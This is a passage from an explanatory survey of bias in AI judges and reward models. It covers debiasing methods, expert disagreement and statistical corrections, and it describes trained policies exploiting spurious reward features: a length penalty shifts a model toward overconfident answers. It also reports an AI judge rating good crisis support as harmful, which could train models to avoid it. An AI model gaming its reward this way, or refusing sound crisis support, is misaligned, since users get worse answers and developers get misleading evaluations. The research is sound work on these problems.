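Developers can also retrain the judge to resist particular biases. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, started with ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o write more bad answers with a misleading feature, such as a subtle mistake stated in a confident tone. For position bias and misleading context, they changed how the existing answers were presented. GPT-4o then checked whether the original good answer was still the best, and they discarded the 11.9% of new examples that failed.

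A judge that writes out its verdicts first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias, then received rewards for correct verdicts through reinforcement learning. A reward model instead learned to score the good answer above the ordinary bad answer and the misleading ones together. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after an irrelevant change.

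| Judge | Trained without biased examples | Trained with biased examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge that writes verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% |

The reward models trained with biased examples also had a different training objective, but most of the improvement came from the examples. Training on the examples with the old objective cut the Qwen reward model's rate to 14.4%.

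The more robust models were somewhat less accurate on difficult comparisons. On JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.7%, and the Qwen reward model's from 60.9% to 58.3%. Training the Qwen judge on more biased pairs, as many as ordinary ones, made it no more robust, and its accuracy on a third benchmark was 53.2% instead of 60.7%.

One result suggests the training may have overcorrected. The retrained Qwen reward model was right on 75.5% of the unaltered pairs but 80.5% of the altered ones, which should have been harder. Most alterations put the misleading feature in the worse answer, and so did the training examples. The model may have learned that a citation or a confident tone signals a bad answer. If so, it would mark down a doctor's advice even when the confidence was justified. The extra training examples for gender and race also put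 the identity cue in the bad answer, so a judge could learn to penalise any mention of identity. The overall rates in the table don't show whether either bias became smaller.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in three stages, one of which taught it to keep its verdict when the order, length or formatting changed. Its agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without this debiasing stage, agreement still reached 75.7%, so most of the improvement came from the other two stages. Both methods require the developer to know already which biases to train against.

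### Correcting the judge's confidence

A developer can leave the judge as it is and correct its stated confidence afterwards. A judge is *calibrated* if people agree with 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. But it may be calibrated overall and still be overconfident whenever one answer is much longer. *Multicalibration* requires the judge to be calibrated within many groups of comparisons at once. Let $f$ be the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, and let $Y$ be 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 otherwise. The bias for group $g$ is then

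$$\text{bias}_g=\max_I\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y-f\mid g,\ f\in I\,]\,\big|$$

where $I$ runs over bands of confidence, such as 70% to 80%. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the first answer in cases where that answer is much longer, while people prefer it only 65% of the time. The gap is 15 points, and the correction lowers the judge's confidence in such cases to about 65%.

The method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* requires pairs of answers that people have already compared. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content. A program then searches the differences between the two lists in each pair for patterns associated with errors in the judge's confidence. The developer doesn't have to name a bias in advance if the errors it causes leave a pattern in these numbers.

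Across five sets of human preferences, the median error fell by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favouring related models. No competing method cut these errors by more than 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, because some of the corrected confidences crossed 50% and changed the verdict. Telling the program which answer was longer cut the remaining length error by about a third.

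The method needs a lot of human labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a set of 73,900 comparisons, but 13.4% on a set of 709. Rare groups are therefore the hardest to protect, and the paper warns that groups missing from the human labels may get no protection. The correction also makes the judge's ratings more like those of the people who supplied the labels. If they perceive African American Language (AAL) as rude, the corrected judge will learn to rate it that way, which is a reason to choose the labellers carefully.

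Small errors can still matter if the corrected confidences become training labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the labeller still prefers one 52.5% of the time. In the idealised calculation used earlier for urgent referrals, a policy that gave that answer 50% of the time before training would give it 73% of the time afterwards at β = 0.1.

### Combining judges during training

Using several judges may help if they make different mistakes. Most earlier work combined judges only for evaluation, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested combining them in training in *Judging the Judges*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical prompts and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, first with one judge at a time and then with two.

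Their method has two parts. The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. Instead of taking only the judge's rating from 1 to 5, the team read the probability it assigned to each rating and calculated the average rating $E$ and the variance. Each judge's weight is

$$c=\frac{1}{1+\text{variance}}$$

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, while the other assigns equal probability to 1 and 5. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 4, so its weight is only 0.2. The combined rating is 3.8, close to the first judge's 4.

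The second part drops disputed answers. If an answer's two ratings differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), it receives the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between these answers, so the disputed one has no influence.

| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
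| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

A plain average of two judges did worse than the better judge alone, and most of the gain came from dropping disputed answers. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the final grader, but the best combination also came first when a model from another family regraded the answers. On a science benchmark, its advantage over the best single judge was small (0.412 against 0.406) and not statistically significant.

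The size of the medical gain is less certain than it looks in the table. When the team varied the threshold on a smaller test, dropping 5% of the answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. It is hard to see why dropping only 2% would lower the score so much, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The science experiment averaged five runs for each method, but the confidence intervals for the medical scores reflect only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs.

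Neither part of the method corrects a bias that the judges share. If both judges underrate an answer by one point, their average is also one point too low, and because they agree, the answer stays in the training data. The juries in Rwanda had this problem with demographic bias. Liu and colleagues add that dropping disputed answers may discard the one correct objection. If one judge notices that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy and the other misses it, the policy learns nothing from the case. Liu and colleagues advise developers to audit models trained this way for bias, especially in health.

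### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Another approach is to include fairness in the reward model's training objective, which requires defining it. *Demographic parity* requires the same rate of favourable outcomes in every group. For example, an employer might shortlist 30% of the men and 30% of the women who apply. *Equalised odds* requires equal rates across groups among people who should receive the same outcome. The employer must then shortlist qualified men at the same rate as qualified women, and unqualified men at the same rate as unqualified women. If half the men who apply are qualified but only 30% of the women are, shortlisting exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity.

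Choi and colleagues adapt both definitions to preference labels. Let $p$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. For any two groups $i$ and $j$, demographic parity limits the difference in the average of $p$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=i]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid S=j]\,\big|\le\gamma$$

Here $S$ is the group and $\gamma$ the permitted gap. Equalised odds applies a similar limit twice, once to the pairs that the reward model ranks as people did and once to those it ranks the other way. The training objective is

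$$\min_\phi\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ L(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $L$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and $C$ measures how far the gaps exceed their limits. The weight $\lambda$ grows for as long as a gap is too large, which forces the reward model to reduce it.

The team trained reward models on preferences grouped by social and demographic traits and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. The right answer to its ambiguous questions is "unknown", because the context doesn't settle them. The bias score of Google's small Gemma 2 model fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity and to 13.0 with equalised odds, with almost no change in accuracy. The scores of two other small models fell less with parity, from 11.9 and 11.4 to about 9.1.

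These comparisons were with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data. The tests also used the reward models to choose among given answers or to pick the best of ten generated ones, so the claim that fairness carries over to a trained policy rests mainly on the team's proof.

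The constraint requires knowing which group each example belongs to, but a developer who hides identity details may have discarded that information. The statistical error in the guarantee also depends on the size of the smallest group, and is ten times as large with 100 examples as with 10,000. Because $p$ measures agreement with human labels, a reward model can satisfy demographic parity by reproducing prejudiced labels equally well for every group.

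### Scoring the fairness of a model's reasoning

Hall and colleagues built a reward model that scores the fairness of each step in a model's reasoning, so that biased arguments count for less in the decision. Llama models wrote 255,000 reasoning steps in answer to BBQ questions, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of them as biased. The researchers then trained the reward model, a small Llama model, on these labels.

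To make a decision, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The fairness model gives each chain an average score $s$, and a weighted vote over the answers decides the outcome, with each chain's weight proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ gives the fairness scores more influence. In one example about a defendant's risk of reoffending, a chain that relied on the criminal record scored 0.93, and a chain that treated race as a risk factor scored 0.70. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the first chain had about three times the weight of the second.

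On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, the method cut the gap between Black and white defendants in false predictions of reoffending by 25% to 75% without losing accuracy. It also narrowed gender gaps by more than 20% in predicting occupations from biographies, and gaps related to religion and sexual orientation by up to 40% in moderating online comments. When another company's model wrote the reasoning, the method did worse than a simple majority vote on one of the two COMPAS fairness measures.

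The method replaces one AI judgement with another. On a sample that three of the researchers also labelled, GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels 75% of the time, while the humans matched each other 88% of the time. It sometimes made mistakes that the method is meant to correct, such as flagging harmless mentions of a group, missing implicit bias, and accepting invented details that rested on stereotypes. The method also assumes that biased decisions come with visibly biased reasoning, yet the judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the labels that had influenced them. It takes a lot of computation, because every decision requires 32 chains of reasoning. The researchers did not train a policy on the fairness scores.

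### When removing one bias strengthens another

The features that a reward model wrongly favours often occur together, so removing the reward for one can push the policy towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this problem and explains why ordinary tests miss it.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for a long answer and one point for a confident tone, although neither makes an answer better. Half the starting model's answers are long and cautious, and the other half are short and confident. Both kinds earn one point, so training leaves the balance unchanged. If a developer then removes the point for length, cautious answers earn nothing and confident ones still earn a point. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $e^2\approx7.4$, so 88% of its answers are confident. The reward for confidence hasn't changed,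 but the reward for length no longer offsets it.

Now suppose that length and tone are unrelated in the starting model's answers, and that half of the answers are confident. Training raises that share to 88% whether or not the reward model gives a point for length, so the same correction has no effect on tone. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish the two cases, because the reward model and the correction are the same in both and only the starting model differs.

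Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four starting models for which every measurement on the fixed test answers is the same, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. After the same correction, training has four different results:

- The answers improve, and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- The answers improve, but another irrelevant feature changes too.
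- Another irrelevant feature changes, and the answers don't improve.
- The answers get worse because the correction went too far.

The proof shows that such cases exist, not how common they are. But it applies to any accuracy score on fixed answers, including RewardBench scores, and testing more answers of the same kind would not help.

To test whether substitution happens in practice, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a leading reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and ran the training four times at each penalty strength.

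| Trained model | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (word fragments) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues expect such a shift because a length penalty discourages caveats and reward models respond to the more confident tone.

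The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the harm. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may have given the model less room to work out the facts. The penalty was also fixed rather than estimated from the reward model's actual length bias, so it may have been too strong. Even so, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. Liu and colleagues also tried a length penalty in their medical training. It halved the average length and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314 on a smaller test, but the overall score doesn't show whether the model became overconfident.

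A length penalty could also favour sycophantic responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, sycophancy did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

The team then retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the team also measured the correlation within prompts. On a general benchmark, four of the corrected models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. Accuracy on these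 problems fell by 3.6 points when one of the corrected models was used to pick the best of several answers.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the original and corrected rewards separately, either to train a policy or to pick the best of several answers, and then comparing the results on quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. A developer should repeat the comparison with at least two different starting models. The comparison can rule out substitution only among the features the developer measures.

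A similar problem could arise with bias against groups. If a developer removes the effect of a stated race, training might rely more on dialect or postcode. The experiments did not test this, but Hofmann and colleagues found that open prejudice shrank while dialect prejudice remained, so correcting one form does not necessarily correct the other. The proof also gives a reason to test Choi and colleagues' fairness guarantee on trained policies, because they enforce their constraint on a fixed set of preference pairs and training changes the answers a policy gives.

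### Tests on judges and tests on trained models

| Remedy | What it requires | Where researchers measured the effect | Bias against groups measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging both orders | Twice as many judgements | Judge | No |
| Hiding identity details | No remaining clues to identity | Occupation classifiers | Yes, gender |
| Rewarding precision as well as recall | A grader that knows the facts | Trained policy | No |
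| Training on biased examples | A list of known biases | Judge | Race and gender cues, within an overall rate |
| Multicalibration | Many human labels | Judge | No |
| Two judges, disputed answers dropped | Judges with different faults | Trained policy | No |
| Fairness constraints | Group membership of each example | Reward model choosing answers | Yes |
| Scoring the fairness of reasoning | Bias that is visible in the reasoning | Weighted vote on decisions | Yes |

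The tests on trained policies measured answer quality, and most of the tests for group bias examined only a judge, a reward model or a vote. A developer of a medical or hiring model therefore can't assume that any of these remedies will make the finished model fairer. To find out, the developer would have to train one policy with the remedy and one without, and compare how they treat the groups concerned.

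## How far can human experts correct AI feedback?

A few hundred expert labels can correct the average error in thousands of AI labels, provided the experts judge a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts. The correction moves the labels towards the experts' opinion, so it is only as good as that opinion. Lee and colleagues called trained experts the gold standard for medicine, law and employment, but experts in all three fields often disagree, and some of their disagreements follow a pattern.

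### How often experts agree

The largest set of medical judgements comes from the check of HealthBench's grader, in which 186 physicians decided whether answers met 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 29,511 cases, most of them judged by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

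Differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13% of both clear cases and cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Even so, missing or ambiguous information explained just 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but this couldn't be measured because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

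Agreement among lawyers depends heavily on the task. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa but works for any number of raters. Two licensed Greek lawyers who scored answers to bar exam questions for *GreekBarBench* (2025) reached 0.74. Legal experts who assessed technical documents against AI regulation for *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reached 0.65, and they gave one credit-scoring file scores of 1, 5 and 5. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators who judged whether simplified legal text kept its legal meaning reached only 0.10.

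Recruiters did poorly too. Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' résumés each. Two recruiters who read the same résumé agreed on whether to interview the candidate 64% of the time, against 53% expected by chance. Their estimates of the candidate's chance of passing a technical interview differed by 41 percentage points on average. Judged by each engineer's first mock interview, the recruiters' decisions were right 55% of the time. One mock interview is a rough test of ability, so some decisions may have been wrongly counted as errors, but that doesn't affect the measured disagreement between recruiters.

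### Experts' own biases

Averaging many experts' judgments removes random disagreement, but not preferences they share. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters were 35% more likely to pick candidates who had worked at a well-known technology company. When they rejected someone, they usually cited a missing skill, but the best predictor of rejection was the lack of a famous employer. Like AI judges' explanations, their stated reasons were a poor guide to their bias. They were also 21% more likely to pick Black or Hispanic candidates, perhaps because of their employers' diversity guidelines. In Rwanda, clinicians favoured answers written by people.

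Experts can also hold incompatible standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They trained together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

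The ratings for "boundaries", or how clearly the AI acknowledged its limits, show why. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the colleague gave a 4. Those two scores average to 3, and a reward model trained on such averages would learn a rule that no psychiatrist in the study defended.

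A sample of three psychiatrists can show that such conflicts exist but is too small to show how common they are. Asking experts narrower questions may avoid some of these conflicts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated specific features of emotional support, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing a problem.

A rater's judgement may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this *rater state bias*, meaning that the label reflects the rater's current mood, attention or strain as well as the responses. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort over ones that gently redirect the user. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material could shift in the same way. They would still agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement would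 miss the change.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for comforting replies will grow with exposure, and that the resulting models will differ most on prompts about distress and least on neutral ones. Testing the first prediction requires records that only the labelling companies hold. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has measured the effect on preference labels in a real system. Precautions still take little effort. If doctors label every case from one group of patients at the end of a long session, their fatigue will look like a difference between groups, so a developer should shuffle the cases and record the time of each label.

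### What AI labellers do better

An AI labeller is much easier to test for bias than a doctor. A tester can give it the same case in 32 versions with a different patient background each time, as Omar and colleagues did with models giving medical advice. A doctor would recognise the case by the second or third version. Testing doctors this way would also be too expensive. Evaluating 1,000 cases in 32 versions each would cost about $293,000 at the Rwandan study's price for a clinician's evaluation, and under $4,000 at its price for the most expensive AI judge. *JudgeLM* (2023) had already obtained 100,000 GPT-4 judgements for about $4,000.

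AI labellers also work from written criteria, which anyone can read, dispute and change. The psychiatrists' conflicting rules about boundaries, by contrast, became clear only when the researchers interviewed them. Experts can make their judgements more explicit too. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), lawyers' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they assessed a legal answer point by point instead of giving it one overall score.

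The case for consistency is weaker than it first appears, because one model can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly while another may reach different ones. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLM judges were not unanimous on 39% of résumés. A developer who picks one of them gets consistent labels, but those labels also repeat that judge's mistakes.

On some tasks, AI judges now match individual experts. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that on HealthBench's physician-labelled cases, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on a measure of agreement with physicians, while the physicians themselves scored 0.672. In *LEXam* (2025), three Swiss-trained legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10 and differed by nearly two points on average. Three LLM judges also scored the answers, and the lowest of their scores was used as the panel's score. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert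 it was compared with, the panel was closer than that expert to the average of the other two.

Comparisons between experts and AI judges are easy to get wrong. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three legally trained annotators agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.62, while an LLM judge agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.76. The higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than the annotators, because combining labels removes individual quirks and makes the consensus easier for anyone to match than a single colleague's labels. The LEXam comparison avoids this problem by measuring experts and judges against the same averages.

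Even a fair comparison of agreement rates doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. An AI labeller might get 10% of pairs wrong, always by favouring the less urgent advice, while a doctor gets 20% wrong at random. The AI will agree with other doctors more often, but training on its labels can do more harm.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few expert ones

The two kinds of label therefore complement each other: AI labels are plentiful but may be biased, and expert labels are scarce but can reveal the bias. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often doctors would prefer a new health assistant's answers to the old one's. An AI labeller compares 10,000 pairs of answers, and the labeller and doctors both judge another 500. Let $\hat Y$ be 1 if the labeller prefers the new assistant and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be the doctors' verdict. The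 corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

with $N=10{,}000$ and $m=500$. The first term is the AI's answer, and the second is its average error on the pairs that doctors also judged. If the labeller prefers the new assistant 70% of the time in both sets, and the doctors prefer it 55% of the time, the estimate is 70 − (70 − 55) = 55%.

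That is just the doctors' own figure, so the AI labels are useful only if they make it more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, from which the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{m}}$$

Here $p$ is how often the labeller prefers the new assistant, $\theta$ is how often doctors do, and $d$ is the share of pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points. The doctors' 500 labels alone would also give 2.2 points, so the 10,000 AI labels add almost nothing. Using only the AI labels would be worse, because the hospital would get a wrong estimate of 70% with a standard error of only half a point.

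A more accurate AI labeller makes the corrected figure more precise. If the labeller picks the new assistant in 61% of pairs and disagrees with doctors on 10% of pairs, the corrected figure is still 55%, but its standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Doctors working alone would need to label more than 1,100 pairs to match that precision.

| Method | 25% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
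| Doctors' 500 labels alone | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard correction | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Correction with tuned weight | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |

The last row shows a refinement called PPI++, which gives the AI labels less weight when they are less informative. With enough expert labels, it is at least as precise as using the expert labels alone. With very few, it can be less precise, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its software.

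An older correction, borrowed from medical testing, uses the labeller's false positive and false negative rates. Chen and colleagues prove that it is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. In the example with 25% disagreement, the older correction's standard error would be about 3.9 points.

The doctors must judge without seeing the AI's verdict, or the measured error will be too small. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), recruiters saw a hiring system's prediction before they confirmed or changed it, and the AI labeller's values matched theirs in 924 of 927 cases. The developers acknowledge that this doesn't measure how accurate the labeller is when recruiters judge without seeing a prediction. A correction based on such data would change almost nothing, however biased the labeller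 was.

Expert labels can also prevent an unnecessary correction, such as removing an AI judge's preference for longer answers when experts share that preference. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing the preference reduced the share of top summaries recovered from 0.52 to 0.43, because human raters had also scored longer summaries higher.

### From a corrected average to a corrected policy

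A corrected win rate helps a hospital choose between two finished assistants. To train one, a developer has to correct the training signal itself. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference labels. If $\ell(\pi;Z)$ is the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with label $Z$, and $\hat Z$ is the AI's label, the corrected loss is

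$$L(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{AI only}}\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{both}}w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i)-\ell(\pi;Z_i)\big]$$

The first part is ordinary training on AI labels. The second subtracts the average difference between the loss with AI labels and the loss with expert labels, measured on the $n$ pairs that have both.

When the AI and the expert agree, the bracket is zero and the pair has no effect on the correction. When they disagree, the bracket simplifies. Let $a$ be the response the AI preferred and $b$ the one the expert preferred. The pair then adds this amount to the sum that is divided by $n$:

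$$w_i\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty grows as training shifts the policy towards the AI's choice and away from the expert's. The penalty has no lower limit, so a large model could in principle keep reducing its loss by memorising the few disputed pairs. The team's proofs rule this out by assuming rewards are bounded.

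The weight $w_i$ matters if different models wrote the AI-labelled and expert-labelled responses. It is the probability of the pair under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the expert-labelled ones. If each response in the pair is twice as likely under the first model, the pair gets a weight of 4.

Xia and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Under their stronger assumptions, the part of the bound due to expert labels scales with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI and the experts disagree and $n$ is the number of expert labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this part as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

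To test the method, the team planted a known bias in each AI judge, so the judges agreed with the target labels on only 63 to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table compares ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, the corrected version, and DPO trained entirely on target labels.

| Task | Planted bias: judge favours | Mixed labels | Corrected | All target labels |
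|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | First response in close cases | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer summaries | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Text the judge finds most probable | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The figures are win rates, measured against the starting model for reviews and against responses from existing datasets for the other tasks. The correction closed roughly a third to a half of the gap with the same target labels that ordinary DPO had mixed with the AI's labels. The gain on dialogue is within the margin of error, and each result comes from a single training run. A companion method, which estimates preference probabilities without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, did slightly worse on summaries than its uncorrected version.

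No human experts labelled data for these experiments. A reward model supplied the target labels for reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue. GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in training, judged the results in the last two rows of the table. The experiments show that the method can recover one consistent set of preferences from biased labels. The preferences of a panel of doctors who disagree are harder to recover, and a bias against a group of people may be harder to correct than a planted preference for length.

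The method also needs many expert labels. In a further test with 14,764 summary prompts, target labels for 5% of them (about 740) raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-6 Luna, by only 0.4 points. Labels for 20% (about 2,950) raised it by 2.2 points.

### A separate correction for each group

One correction for everyone can make things worse for a minority. Suppose an AI labeller prefers urgent referral 4 points more often than doctors do for patients who write in standard English, and 16 points less often for those who write in a dialect. If one patient in ten writes in the dialect, the average error is

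$$0.9\times4-0.1\times16=2\text{ points}$$

Subtracting 2 points everywhere would make the overall referral rate exactly right and halve the error for the larger group, but it would increase the shortfall for dialect speakers from 16 points to 18.

The developers of MeditronFO compared two graders on HealthBench and found that Gemma-4-31B scored the same model 6.9 points above OpenAI's published result on the full benchmark and 11.6 points above it on the hardest part. The difference also varied with the type of criterion, so they concluded that no single constant could remove it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that estimates a judge's error rates separately for different parts of the data.

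Correcting each group's figure separately requires enough expert labels in each group. If 500 labels were divided in proportion to group size, only 50 would cover dialect speakers. If doctors prefer urgent referral for 55% of dialect speakers and disagree with the labeller on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 6 points. Giving each group 250 labels would halve that error, but the developer would then have to weight the groups by their true size when calculating an overall figure.

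In Xia and colleagues' loss, the penalty on each disputed pair depends on the prompt, rather than being one constant for everyone. With enough expert labels, the policy could learn that the AI errs in opposite directions for the two groups. But it can learn this only from disputed pairs, and 50 labelled pairs from dialect speakers would include about ten of them.

### Which cases to send to experts

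A developer who can't afford experts for every case might let the AI label the easy ones and send the rest to experts. This works only if the AI can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. Most of the AI judges in the German exam study almost never abstained, even on the hardest questions.

Predicting which cases will divide experts is also difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement between physicians from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model would pick out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. They cite earlier work on diabetic eye disease in which the equivalent figure was 78%, so routing cases by predicted disagreement may suit standardised images better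 than open-ended advice. When a conversation lacks important facts, supplying them may be more useful than adding another doctor.

Routing by seriousness is simpler, since a developer can decide in advance that every case involving suicide, eviction or a dangerous drug goes to a person. AI judges may need human help with these cases. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), an LLM judge matched individual clinicians on overall preference but matched them somewhat less closely on safety. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o and clinicians disagreed 232 times. The most common disagreement, a fifth of the total, was that GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high where a clinician saw best practice. Training on such labels could teach a model to avoid good crisis support.

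But one expert may not be enough in serious cases. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about most other kinds. If only one psychiatrist judges each such case, the label depends on which psychiatrist it is. Several experts should judge each case independently, and the developer should record any disagreement instead of training on the average.

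The greatest weakness of routing by confidence is that experts never see the cases where the labeller is confident but biased. Suppose an AI labeller has low confidence on 2,000 of 10,000 cases, and doctors who review those cases find that its errors cancel out. On the other 8,000 it has high confidence, but it picks the less urgent advice 10 percentage points too often. A correction based on the doctors' labels would be zero, so the full set of labels would still be off by 8 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference fails here because it assumes that the expert-labelled cases are a random sample.

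The developer can remedy this by also sending experts a random sample of each group's confident cases. If a fault affects 5% of a group's confident labels, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty label. The developer can combine these checks with the cases the labeller escalated by weighting each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If doctors see every uncertain case but only 2% of the confident ones, each confident case they check counts 50 times.

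## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

Expert labels can make an AI labeller more accurate, but they don't determine who may set its standard or who is accountable to a person harmed by a model trained on its labels. As of December 2026, most of the relevant law applies only to the finished system. The European Union's AI Act will also require some developers to examine labelled training data for bias, but not before December 2027.

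### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Even if an AI labeller agrees with physicians as often as physicians agree with one another, a patient could object that nobody like her had a say in what counts as good advice. Bai and colleagues conceded that their own constitution had this problem, and they wanted a wider group to rewrite it.

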